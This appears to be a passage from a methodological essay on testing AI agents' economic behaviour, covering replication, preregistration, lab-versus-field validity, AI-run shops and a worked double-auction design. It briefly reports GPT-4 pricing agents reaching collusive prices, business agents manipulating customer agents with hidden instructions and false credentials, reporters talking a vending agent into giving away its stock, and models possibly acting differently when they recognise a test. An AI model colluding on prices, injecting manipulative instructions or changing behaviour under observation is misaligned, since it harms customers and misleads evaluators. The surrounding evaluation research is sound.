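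If two groups of students come from roughly the same population and only one shows an effect, the original finding is in doubt. But developers train models differently, so a mismatch between two models doesn't cast the same doubt. When o3-mini defected in games where GPT-4o had cooperated, the result refuted the claim that language models in general are cooperative, but it didn't cast doubt on the GPT-4o finding.

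Researchers can also combine these changes. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) runs a prisoner's dilemma on GPT-5.2 and three other models, varying how the prompt describes the agent's persona, frames the game and presents the agent's memory of earlier rounds. This design can show whether a change in wording affects every model in the same way or only one.

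Replicating a result in a different game is the hardest test. It also matters most to someone deploying an agent, because the agent's work won't look like any of the games in the study.

### Twelve studies and seven recommendations

Wang and colleagues compared the procedures of twelve published experiments on language models, four of them from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Three of the experiments set the temperature of OpenAI's models to 0, five set it to 1, one used 0.7, two tried several values and one didn't report it. Four described a hypothetical payment, six didn't, and two did so only for some tasks. Only one checked whether the model understood the instructions. Two studies of the same game could therefore get different results just because their procedures differ.

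To find out which of these choices matter, they ran their own experiments on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the first experiment, they ran 100 simulations per condition, each with 25 budget decisions about either risk or sharing money. They measured consistency using the critical cost efficiency index, on which 1 means perfectly consistent.

| Procedure | Llama, risk | Llama, sharing | Qwen, risk | Qwen, sharing |
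|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision at a time, open answers | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| All 25 decisions in one prompt | 0.841 | 0.756 | 0.739 | 0.889 |
| Multiple choice | 0.853 | 0.936 | 0.902 | 0.916 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 under all three procedures. Two of their differences were statistically significant, although neither was larger than 0.006. Lin warns that models' answers vary so little that trivial differences can pass a significance test.

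Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no significant effect on consistency. Multiplying the stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000 lowered Qwen's score on the risk decisions from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802, although the relative payoffs stayed the same. Wang and colleagues report no such decline for the other models.

They also assigned the models 14 personas, such as an elderly person or a mathematician, and none significantly changed any model's consistency. But in the second experiment, which used the dictator, ultimatum, public goods and bomb risk games, personas changed 36 percent of the 280 decisions tested. Occupations had more effect than age, gender, education or ethnicity. Switching to multiple choice changed 55 percent of decisions, so the answer format can matter as much as the persona.

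Wang and colleagues end with seven recommendations:

1. Use the model's default temperature and fix the random seed.
2. Don't assign a persona unless the research question requires one.
3. Include the usual payment instructions, so that results are comparable with human experiments.
4. Give examples and comprehension questions, especially for complex tasks.
5. Ask a series of questions one at a time in the same conversation.
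6. Let the model answer freely instead of choosing from a list.
7. Report the share of unusable answers.

The third recommendation has the weakest support. Wang and colleagues removed the payment text only from the budget decisions, where this made little difference to consistency. In the risk task, they removed it and also replaced the instruction to maximize payoffs with one to choose the solutions the model liked most. They didn't remove the payment text from the dictator game or the other games, so we don't know whether it affects generosity.

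If everyone followed these rules, studies would be easier to compare, but researchers might stop noticing how much their results depend on the rules. An experimenter who always asks for open answers will never find out whether multiple choice would have reversed the result. It would be better to use the standard procedure for the main comparison and vary it in additional runs.

All four models are now old, and the differences between the larger and smaller ones suggest that some of these problems fade as models improve. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues registered a trial that describes two experiments on people and lists no newer models. In one, 300 people would make the budget decisions all at once, one at a time with their earlier answers visible, or one at a time without them. In the other, 200 people would play the games with open or multiple-choice answers. If the answer format shifts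 people's choices too, its effect on models is partly an ordinary measurement problem.

### Models that change or disappear

A provider can change the version of a model behind a name without changing the name. Lin cites a study in which GPT-4's performance on several benchmarks shifted substantially between its March and June 2023 versions. Researchers can request a dated version, but *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that provider updates may change results even when version identifiers match.

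Zheng and colleagues had this problem with a DeepSeek model. They used different model identifiers for the runs with and without interaction and didn't record the exact versions, so any difference between those runs could come from the interaction or from a change of model.

A random seed doesn't guarantee identical answers either. The seed is a number that starts the program's random draws, so the same seed should produce the same draws. But computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order, which can happen on different hardware, can give a slightly different total. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. This can happen even when the program always picks the most likely word. Many providers don't offer a seed. Of the four companies in *Measuring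 and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, only OpenAI did.

Models also go out of service. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in the study could no longer be queried on August 17, 2026. One was the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which had gone out of service a month earlier. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model like this can still run it, which is a good reason to include at least one in every study. Researchers can't do this with proprietary models. Anthropic deprecated a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the work for *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), and the researchers had to finish their runs before the cutoff date.

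When the original model is no longer available, its saved answers are the only evidence of how it behaved. Other researchers can reanalyze those answers and run the experiment on a newer model, but they can't check whether the original model would answer the same way again.

Publishing instructions makes human experiments easier to replicate, but a later model may have been trained on the published paper, including its results. If it makes the same choices as the model in the paper, it may share that model's tendency or be repeating the published results. Researchers can reduce the risk of repetition by generating new payoffs and stories, and by withholding some versions until after the next test.

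### Predictions written down first

Because runs are cheap, a researcher can keep trying new wordings until one produces the expected result. With 20 independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level is 64 percent. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering a study, which means publishing their predictions and analysis plan before they collect data. Belotti and colleagues preregistered their test of piece rates.

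*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) includes two experiments on Claude Opus 4.8. Before running them, Qian posted the predictions, the range of results that would count as a pass, and the conditions for calling the result a failure or inconclusive.

In the first experiment, agents received different clues about three coin flips and bet on the outcome. All the bets went into a pool, and the agents who bet on the correct outcome shared it in proportion to their bets. Qian predicted that the difference between two agents' average growth in log wealth would equal the difference in how much information their stated beliefs contained. Both agents faced the same odds, so the odds cancel out of the comparison.

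Complete information about one coin flip is worth 0.693 on the scale Qian used. Qian set the largest allowed error at 0.05 in advance, and the largest actual error was 0.0457. Readers might have suspected a limit so close to the result if Qian had chosen it afterward. The prediction is less ambitious than it sounds because, as Qian acknowledges, the equation must hold if the agents state exactly the right probabilities. The test therefore mainly measured how accurate their probabilities were.

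A related prediction was that two agents with identical clues would end up about equally rich in at least four of five markets. They did so in only two. Agents often bet everything they had, so one unlucky difference between the two could ruin one of them for good. Qian reported the prediction as a failure and did not change the threshold.

In the second experiment, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One reward drew them toward position 12, while a control bonus drew them toward position 0. A theory of gradual responses predicted how far they would end up from position 0, but it applied only if the agents stayed spread out. Qian had required a variance of at least 5.31, a quarter of what random scatter would give. The highest variance in 72 runs was 4.85, and in most runs the agents gathered in one place. Under the posted rules, the outcome was therefore "cannot answer". Without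 those rules, Qian could have fitted the formula anyway and reported the result.

This experiment also shows why a group of agents should count as one observation. Under one set of payoffs, the agents gathered near the reward in seven runs and near position 0 in the eighth. A researcher who ran the experiment only once would have seen 20 agents in near agreement, and could have concluded either that agents gather near the reward or that they gather near position 0.

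Qian changed the plan three times, each time before starting the runs that the change affected. The third change came after a first attempt in which the program could read only 36 percent of the agents' answers in the betting market. Qian fixed the instructions and reran only the faulty parts, which was sensible, but Qian had already seen the first attempt. The plan also didn't cover a case that came up, so another test had no verdict.

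The data and saved answers are public, so anyone can recompute the results for free. Repeating the experiment would cost about $139. All the main results came from one model, and Qian says other companies' models still need to be tested. Low costs weaken preregistration in general, because a researcher could run an experiment privately before posting a "prediction". Replication by another team protects against this better than preregistration does.

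### What a report should contain

A report on an experiment with AI agents should include:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the runs
- every prompt in full, with the scaffold, any payment text and whether the prompt called the payment hypothetical
- the temperature, reasoning setting, token limit and seed, or a note that the provider doesn't allow the researcher to set them
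- all the raw answers, including refusals, and the share that were unusable
- the unit of analysis, the number of wordings, models or markets, and the correlation within each group
- every wording, model and setting the researchers tried, including those they abandoned
- the predictions and the rules for failure, with the date they were posted and any later changes
- which of the four kinds of repetition the researchers carried out, and the claim it supports

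## Whether behavior in the laboratory predicts behavior in real markets

An evaluator who certifies a purchasing agent after a few games is predicting what the agent will do with real money. The accuracy of that prediction depends on the games' external validity, the extent to which their results hold for other settings, stakes, subjects and times. Smith thought that laboratory results hold elsewhere under similar conditions, a principle he called parallelism. Some economists doubt this so strongly that they would study every serious question with field experiments, which are run in working markets.

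### The case for the field

Much of the doubt that laboratory behavior predicts market behavior comes from John List's study of baseball card dealers. He asked experienced dealers to play a game in which a buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses the quality of the goods. Dealers gave better quality to buyers who offered more, although the rules didn't require it. They did the same when they sold real cards in the laboratory. List then sent buyers to the dealers' stalls at a card show without telling the dealers about the experiment. When dealers thought a customer couldn't have the card graded or was unlikely to return, they gave little or no extra quality for a higher price.

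Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, explain results like this with a simple formula:

utility = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

Here a is the action, W is its effect on the person's wealth, and M is its moral cost or benefit. M depends on the stakes v, the strength n of the social norm against the action, and the scrutiny s from other people. Suppose a dealer can save 20 dollars by handing over a scuffed card. If doing so feels as bad as losing 15 dollars at her stall and 30 dollars in front of an experimenter, she will cheat at her stall and be honest in the laboratory, even though her preferences are the same in both places.

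Scrutiny can have a large effect on behavior. In one dictator game, 46 percent of people gave away at least 3 of their 10 dollars, but only 16 percent did when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. Other experiments have cast doubt on this result. The effect of stakes is less consistent. Raising the sum from 10 to 100 dollars cut the median gift from 40 to 20 percent of the total in one study, while another found no visible difference between 10 and 40 dollars.

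People also bring their own context to a game. The Orma, a herding people in Kenya, recognized the public goods game as a *harambee*, their customary collection for projects such as a school or a road, and gave generously. An experimenter who didn't know about the custom could have mistaken their generosity for a general taste for giving.

The people who volunteer for experiments may be unusual too. Some of List's dealers refused to take part in the laboratory experiment and later took part in the field experiment without knowing it. They treated customers somewhat worse than the volunteers did, though the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

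Laboratory games also restrict what people can do. In a standard dictator game, the most selfish option is to keep everything. When experimenters also let dictators take up to 10 dollars from the other player, the dictators gave little. Some people have paid to avoid the game altogether. Most experiments also last only an hour or two, and behavior can change after that. Uri Gneezy and List gave some workers an unexpected raise and found that they worked harder than the others for a few hours, after which the difference disappeared.

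Perhaps the most worrying evidence for an evaluator comes from a study that observed the same people inside and outside the laboratory. People who had never given to certain charities gave them 60 percent of their money in a laboratory experiment. A researcher who saw only the experiment would have taken them for regular donors.

Levitt and List reach a milder conclusion than the field-first view. They accept that experiments can reveal mechanisms and think a laboratory estimate is better than none if a theory accounts for the likely bias. They also expect people to be more generous in some real settings than in the laboratory, for example when their children are watching.

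*Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) defends laboratory experiments, arguing that they measure different quantities from field experiments, so neither can replace the other. A dictator game can show how much giving changes when it becomes cheaper to give, but that result may not predict the effect of a tax break on donations.

### The defense of the laboratory

Smith answered the charge that laboratory experiments are unrealistic long before this debate. He argued that if an experiment omits a feature of real markets that the theory under test also omits, the criticism applies to the theory as much as to the experiment. He also asked critics for field data showing that people behave differently outside the laboratory, because without such data the criticism is only speculation. If critics have the data, he argued, economists should extend the theory to account for the difference.

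He added that an artificial experiment can explain why something is rare in ordinary markets. When Fouraker and Siegel had two or three sellers compete with identical products, prices tended to fall to the competitive level. Few real industries look like this, and the experiment suggests that this is because competing with identical products is unprofitable, so firms try to make their products different.

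List's card study provides the kind of data Smith asked for. Colin Camerer reanalyzed the data and found that some of the differences were only marginally significant under other statistical tests, but he agreed with List that dealers delivered lower quality at the show than in the laboratory.

Camerer's broader defense is that laboratory and field results mostly agree when compared directly. *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024) reports that he counted more than 20 studies with good agreement and only two with very different results. The strength of this evidence depends on what the studies compare.

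Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, compared treatment effects in the laboratory and the field. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean exactly the same order, but they warned that researchers choose which pairs of studies to compare. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, asked whether people who are generous in games are also generous elsewhere. In the studies they reviewed, the average correlation was 0.14, and about 40 percent of the correlations were statistically significant. In their own experiment, which observed the same people in several games and several field situations, the games explained field behavior poorly.

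Both findings can be true, because a change that makes people more generous in the laboratory may usually do so outside it, even if the most generous people in the laboratory aren't the most generous elsewhere. An evaluator deciding which of several agents to trust needs to predict differences between individuals, and laboratory results have a weaker record of predicting those than of predicting the effects of a change.

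*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) explains that Camerer also distinguishes two purposes for an experiment. The scientific purpose is to find general principles, and the results don't have to predict behavior in a particular market. External validity is crucial when the purpose is to inform policy, because the experimenter wants to forecast what will happen in a particular place.

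The economists George Loewenstein and James Cox have a similar disagreement. Loewenstein argued that emotions and social context influence real decisions, so experiments that rely on money alone have limited external validity. In a reply that Gneezy quotes, Cox said that if a theory fails in a laboratory experiment with induced values, "then it has failed", and that a different outcome in the field is no reason to disregard the laboratory result.

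Cox is right about theories that claim to apply everywhere, because one good counterexample is enough to refute them. His argument is much less useful to someone deploying an agent. If GPT-4o fails to maximize points in a prisoner's dilemma, we can reject the claim that it always maximizes its stated payoff, but we still don't know whether it will overpay a supplier. A certificate has Camerer's policy purpose, so its issuer has to promise something about how the agent will behave in a particular market.

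### What changes when the subject is an AI agent

Selection is less of a problem with AI agents than with people. An evaluator can test the same model version that a company plans to deploy, whereas student volunteers may not resemble professional buyers. Some selection remains because companies choose which models to use, write their own instructions and replace agents that lose money. The agents in a market may therefore behave differently from the same models with default settings.

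A model can't feel embarrassed about being watched, but it may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Evaluators can copy List's method by sending an agent's shop customers who seem ordinary. This should work at least as well as it did with card dealers, as long as the customers' messages don't read as if evaluators wrote them.

In the field, the principal bears a real loss when the model makes a mistake, so the evaluator can measure that loss without having to assign values. This doesn't solve the problem of stakes, since the model still isn't paid.

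Differences in context between the laboratory and the market are a bigger problem for agents than for people. Adding one sentence about honesty changed Erlei and Meub's sellers from nearly always cheating on big problems to almost never doing so. A laboratory test that omits a company's standing instructions could therefore give a badly wrong prediction of how its agent will behave. The scaffold matters too, because a model that chooses well from a payoff table may choose badly when it has to find the prices through a search tool and remember them a week later.

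Behavior in the laboratory and in real markets also differs because games restrict the agent's choices. In a dictator game, the agent picks one number, whereas a deployed agent can email suppliers, order stock, hire people or do nothing. Many expensive mistakes have no counterpart in a game with two or three actions.

Finally, real markets contain people who profit from an agent's weaknesses. Levitt and List mention health clubs whose fees take advantage of members' poor judgment and bookmakers who set odds to exploit bettors' biases. The other player in a laboratory game usually has no chance to study the agent for weaknesses, but when an agent runs a vending machine that anyone can message, people have many chances to do so.

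Some of these problems would matter less if evaluators needed only the direction of an effect. Kessler and Vesterlund think this is all that most laboratory studies promise. They use a formula from the economists Armin Falk and James Heckman:

Y = f(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>, …, X<sub>N</sub>),

where Y is the behavior and the Xs are all its causes. Suppose an experimenter changes X<sub>1</sub> and holds the rest fixed. For the size of the effect to carry over, a one-unit change in X<sub>1</sub> must have the same effect from any starting point, whatever the other causes are. For the direction to carry over, Y need only move the same way whenever X<sub>1</sub> rises, and the other causes must never reverse the effect.

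This weaker condition is reasonable for many experiments on people. Adding bidders to an auction should increase the number who overpay, whether they are students or oil executives. But language models sometimes violate it. In Han and colleagues' interrogation game, telling Claude and Gemini that they were selfish made them cooperate more when the penalties were tiny and less when the penalties were larger. An evaluator who tested only one payoff scale could have wrongly predicted the direction of the effect at another.

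### Shops run by AI agents

The best-known field trials put an agent in charge of a small business. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in a trial called Project Vend. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent set prices, managed the stock and talked to customers. The instructions that Willison quotes in *Project Vend* assigned it the objective of generating profits and included the warning that "you go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0".

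Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm where an agent hired the staff and ordered the supplies while people did the catering. In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think of their own online businesses and run them with real money.

| Trial | Set-up | Result |
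|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7, one office shop | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | Several agents, shops in three cities | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Stockholm café | Gemini, $21,000 budget, about four weeks | $5,700 in sales, over $16,000 spent |
| *Make Me a Million-Bench* | Three models, 15 businesses with $1,000 each, 77 hours | All 15 lost money |

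Project Vend's early losses came partly from discounts, which in hindsight fits the laboratory finding that many models give away about half the money in dictator games. But the dictator-game studies described earlier didn't test Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model that ran the shop, and nobody seems to have used them to forecast its discounts. Mistral Small 3.1 gave away far less when it advised a player than when it played the game itself, so an evaluator could have used the laboratory results to predict either large or small discounts.

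For the second phase, Anthropic added customer-management software and put the shopkeeper under another agent, which it called the CEO. According to the technology news site The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. Anthropic reports that weeks with negative profit largely disappeared, although it still sees a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one. The trial is consistent with laboratory studies suggesting that a change of role or instructions can greatly reduce a model's generosity. However, Anthropic kept changing the set-up, so we can't tell how much the CEO contributed.

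Other failures had little to do with generosity. The Stockholm agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. A member of Andon Labs' staff said the agent forgets old orders when they no longer fit within the amount of text the model can take in at once. (The company also hoped that high set-up costs explained some of the losses.) *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar lapse in San Francisco, where an agent dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts but had forgotten the relevant policy it had written itself.

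A dictator game couldn't have predicted these mistakes because it fits in one short prompt. A long simulation has a better chance. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business, an agent has to keep ordering and pricing stock over a long period. IntuitionLabs reports that leading models such as Grok 4 earned thousands of dollars on average in the simulation, compared with $844 for a human, while Claude's real shop lost money at first. The shop's losses don't show that the simulation predicts badly, because the models that succeeded in the simulation weren't the model that ran the shop.

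Real customers were also harder to deal with than simulated ones. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. A simulation can include such customers only if its designers think of them.

The December trial shows how hard it can be to choose which outcome to measure in the field. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, each with a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by average profit even though it lost an average of $89 per business and made no sales. It had spent only $65 per business on advertising.

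An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models. One business that sold printed funeral programs made two sales and lost $503, while another with no sales lost $18. Over 77 hours, then, agents ranked higher mostly by spending less. The ranking is weak evidence of which would have built the best business in a year.

In *Market-Bench*, an earlier laboratory market, few simulated retailers consistently increased their capital, which is roughly in line with the real-market results. But neither that finding nor the thousands of dollars earned in Vending-Bench is a forecast for these businesses, which had to find customers before they could sell anything.

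### Markets with several agents

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) falls between a laboratory game and a field trial. Gagan Bansal, Wenyue Hua and colleagues built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and place orders. In a typical experiment, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. The customers wanted specific things, such as a meal with particular dishes, so the researchers could calculate how much each customer gained and compare the total with the best possible total.

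The best models came close to that optimum when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did much worse when they had to search among many options themselves. All the models also tended to accept the first proposal that looked suitable, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. In a real market, businesses would soon learn to invest in speed.

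The standard games couldn't have revealed this bias, because they involve no search and the offers don't arrive one after another. A simpler laboratory test might even have been reassuring. In Rethink Priorities' gambles, changing the order of the two options didn't affect the choices of three of the four newer models. Those models came out later than the ones in Microsoft's market, so either the bias has faded in newer models or it appears only when the agent must decide whether to wait for another offer.

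Some of the business agents also tried to manipulate customers with false credentials or hidden instructions in their messages. Some models resisted, while others sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses. This resembles what happened to the vending machine, but Microsoft's market used no real money, and its customers and businesses were invented.

Agents can also harm customers by pursuing profit too effectively. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw past prices, sales and profits, set a new price, and wrote notes to use in later periods. The researchers instructed the agents to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents still reached prices above the competitive level.

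Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed those prices. One version told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and another reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, but higher under the first. Wanting to avoid a price war may be one reason, since the agents that set higher prices wrote about it more often in their notes. Lu and colleagues found a similar gap in their pricing experiment with GPT-4o.

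There is little public evidence about language models that set prices for real companies. The closest field study concerns older pricing software at German gas stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in their pricing patterns. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. That is consistent with Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's result, but the software worked differently, and the gas station data can't be used to estimate how much a phrase in a prompt would change a real price.

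### Predicting games that nobody has played

An evaluator can test part of the forecasting problem without a real shop. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) did this for simulated people, using GPT-4o to predict human choices. Their results aren't about how AI agents themselves behave, but an evaluator could use the same method to study that.

Their main worry is that a prompt can fit one game and be useless in the next. Suppose people in a 20-dollar dictator game give away between 6 and 9 dollars. A model told to offer a random amount between 6 and 9 dollars will match them perfectly, but the instruction makes no sense when there are only 5 dollars. "You are self-interested but fair" might match the first game less exactly and still work in the second. The researcher has to test the prompt on a different game, because a bad prompt would also fit any data held back from the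 20-dollar game.

Manning and Horton started with a game in which each player requests an amount from 11 to 20 and gets a bonus for requesting one less than the opponent. A player who expects the opponent to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. They wrote prompts for different depths of this reasoning, found the mixture that best matched people's choices, and checked it on variants of the game. In four new games, its prediction error was 53 to 73 percent lower than that of GPT-4o without special instructions. Prompts based on historical figures or personality types sometimes matched one variant but failed on others.

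For the main test, they generated 883,320 games by combining different ranges of choices, bonuses and ways of dividing the money. Some games rewarded cooperation, while in others one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people each play one. They predicted people's choices using the mixture they had built months earlier. This table compares the probability that the mixture and three other methods assigned to people's actual choices.

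| Compared with | Probability given to people's actual choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 1.54 times as much |
| The game's equilibrium | 1.38 times as much |
| A standard model of limited reasoning | 1.48 times as much |

Drawing the games at random from a set of 883,320 makes it possible to estimate how well the method works across the whole set, but that estimate doesn't extend to games outside it.

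To apply this to an AI agent, an evaluator would estimate its preferences from a few games, define a large family of new games and publish predictions for a random sample of them. She would compare those predictions with simple alternatives, such as assuming that the agent always maximizes the stated payoff. If the fitted preferences predicted no better than that, there would be little reason to trust them to predict how the agent would run a shop. If they predicted better, that would show only that they carry over to other games. Every game in the family would still state its payoffs in a prompt, whereas an agent running a shop has to deal with forgotten orders and persistent customers.

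### A test of predictive validity

An evaluator can test directly whether laboratory behavior predicts field behavior by ranking the same set of models on a laboratory measure and on a field outcome, then calculating the correlation between the two rankings. Psychologists use a similar method to check whether an entrance exam predicts later grades, and they call how well a test predicts such outcomes its predictive validity.

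The laboratory measure and the market measure should reflect the same tendency. Generosity in a dictator game might predict how much revenue an agent gives up through discounts, but there's no particular reason for it to predict whether the agent remembers its orders. Total profit is a poor choice of outcome because it depends on both. The evaluator should also give every model the same scaffold, instructions and kind of shop, so that these don't cause the differences between models.

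Here is an invented example with five models.

| Model | Given away in the dictator game | Revenue given up in discounts | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% | 1 |
| B | 45% | 15% | 1 |
| C | 30% | 8% | 0 |
| D | 10% | 3% | 1 |
| E | 0% | 5% | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, the measure that Coppock and Green used, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / [n(n² − 1)],

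where n is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That sounds impressive, but five models can appear in 120 different orders, and eight of those orders would give a correlation of at least 0.8. Chance alone would therefore produce a result this good about 7 percent of the time. With only three models, as in the December trial, even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six. Several versions from one developer don't add as much evidence as their number suggests, since they may share the same habits.

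Noisy measurements also hide a real relationship. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between models, and the observed correlation is roughly

true correlation × √(laboratory reliability × field reliability).

If the laboratory measure has a reliability of 0.9 and the field measure has a reliability of 0.4, even a perfect relationship between the underlying behaviors would show up as a correlation of about 0.6. The field measure will usually be the less reliable one, because an evaluator can easily run a laboratory game a thousand times. Having each model run only one shop isn't enough, because a single persistent customer could determine how the models rank.

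The laboratory measure also has to predict field behavior better than simpler measures do. More capable models may do better in both games and shops, in which case an ordinary capability score would predict the field outcome just as well. The evaluator should check whether the game still predicts discounts among models of similar ability, and should preregister the measures and the comparison before opening the shops.

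No published study appears to have tested whether AI agents' economic behavior in the laboratory predicts their behavior in real markets. *EconEvals* compared a laboratory measure with models' political slant, which isn't a market outcome. Andon Labs could probably come closest because it tests models in both simulated and real businesses, but its simulations measure business performance rather than preferences such as fairness.

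An evaluator with only one model could instead test whether changing its instructions has similar effects in a game and in a shop. She would make the same change in both, such as adding a sentence about honesty or naming the principal, and see whether behavior moves in the same direction. Coppock and Green's results suggest that this kind of prediction works fairly well for people. The test could show whether a game is a reliable way to try out instructions before giving them to an agent with access to a bank account, though it wouldn't tell a company which model to buy.

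## A market experiment adapted for AI agents, worked through

The experiment below is an illustration with invented data, but the published studies it draws on are real. AI agents buy and sell an abstract good for their principals in a double auction like Smith's. The experimenter assigns each buyer a redemption value. Because the buyers are AI agents, she has to measure how far that value controls what they will pay. If they were people trading for cash, Smith's conditions would let her assume that it does.

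Language models can trade in double auctions. Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, had GPT-4 play all 22 traders in a market Smith ran in 1962, and prices moved around the equilibrium without settling. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated the market ten times with each of three newer models. Theory predicts six trades per round at $2.00. Dispersion in this table is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

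| Traders | Trades, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Dispersion, rounds 1 and 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8, 3.5 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6, 11.7 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7, 28.1 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1, 15.6 | 67% |

GPT-5.4 traded so little partly because its agents improved on each other's offers one cent at a time until the round reached its cap of 300 turns. The agents knew from the prompt that there was a cap but not how large it was, so they couldn't tell how long they could wait before trading.

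Neither study can show whether assigned values control behavior, because both told agents not to trade at a loss. A buyer that never overpays may be obeying the ban. High efficiency wouldn't show this either. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which programs that bid at random came close to human efficiency, but only when a budget rule blocked losing trades.

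### The claim and the market

The experimenter first writes down her claim that an agent told to maximize its principal's earnings will accept any final offer that earns the principal money and refuse any that loses money. This claim is about capability, since the goal is clear and the best answer is known. Testing a claim about tendency, in the sense Fish and colleagues use for their litmus tests, would require sessions with no assigned objective, which could show, for example, whether agents overpay to be fair to sellers.

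Each session has eight buyers and eight sellers, and each agent can trade one unit per round. The buyers' values are 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the sellers' costs are 10, 30, 50 and 70, with two traders at each value or cost. At any price between 50 and 60, six buyers want to buy and six sellers want to sell, so competition should push the price into that range. Together, the traders can gain at most 300 points per round.

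A session lasts eight rounds. Every two rounds, the experimenter rotates the values among the buyers and the costs among the sellers. Each buyer therefore has every value at some point, while market supply and demand stay the same.

The instructions tell a buyer with a value of 60 that its principal receives 60 points minus the price if it buys a unit, and nothing if it doesn't. They also say that the points are hypothetical and that the rules allow purchases at a loss. Struski and colleagues' prompt told the agent that its task was to buy, but these instructions don't, because sometimes the best choice is not to trade. The agents can see how many turns remain, and every new offer must improve on the last by at least two points, which should mostly prevent the one-cent problem.

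The good has no name or description. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had agents trade unspecified heavy metals so that the agents wouldn't rely on real market prices. An unnamed good gives agents even less information about real prices.

### Checking that agents can compute profit

Jia and Yuan only asked their agents to confirm that they understood the rules. Here the experimenter gives separate copies of each agent 20 profit calculations with numbers that don't appear in the instructions. For example, the profit is 15 if the value is 73 and the price is 58, and −6 if the value is 35 and the price is 41.

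She includes an agent in the main analysis only if it gets all 20 right. An agent that is right 86 percent of the time would pass about one time in 20. She still reports how many agents failed and how they traded, because a company could deploy one of them without running this check.

### Finding the highest price an agent will accept

Ordinary trades don't reveal the most a buyer would pay. A buyer with a value of 100 has no reason to pay 86 when sellers are asking 55. Bids don't reliably reveal it either, because a sensible buyer starts low and because bids can depend on who moves first. In Struski and colleagues' GPT-5.4 markets, the side that moved second nearly always opened at its own reservation price, and so asked for no profit, while the other side's opening offers varied widely.

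The experimenter can get around this by copying the AI agents. After each buyer has traded for one round with a given value, she pauses the market and makes many copies of the buyer, including its memory. Each copy gets one final offer and either accepts it or ends the round without a unit. The offers are at odd prices from 1 to 129, so none gives the principal a gain of exactly zero. If copies accept every price up to 59 and refuse 61 and above, she records 60 as the highest accepted price. She then deletes the copies and resumes the market, and the original agents have no record of the offers. She can test sellers in the same way to find the lowest price they accept.

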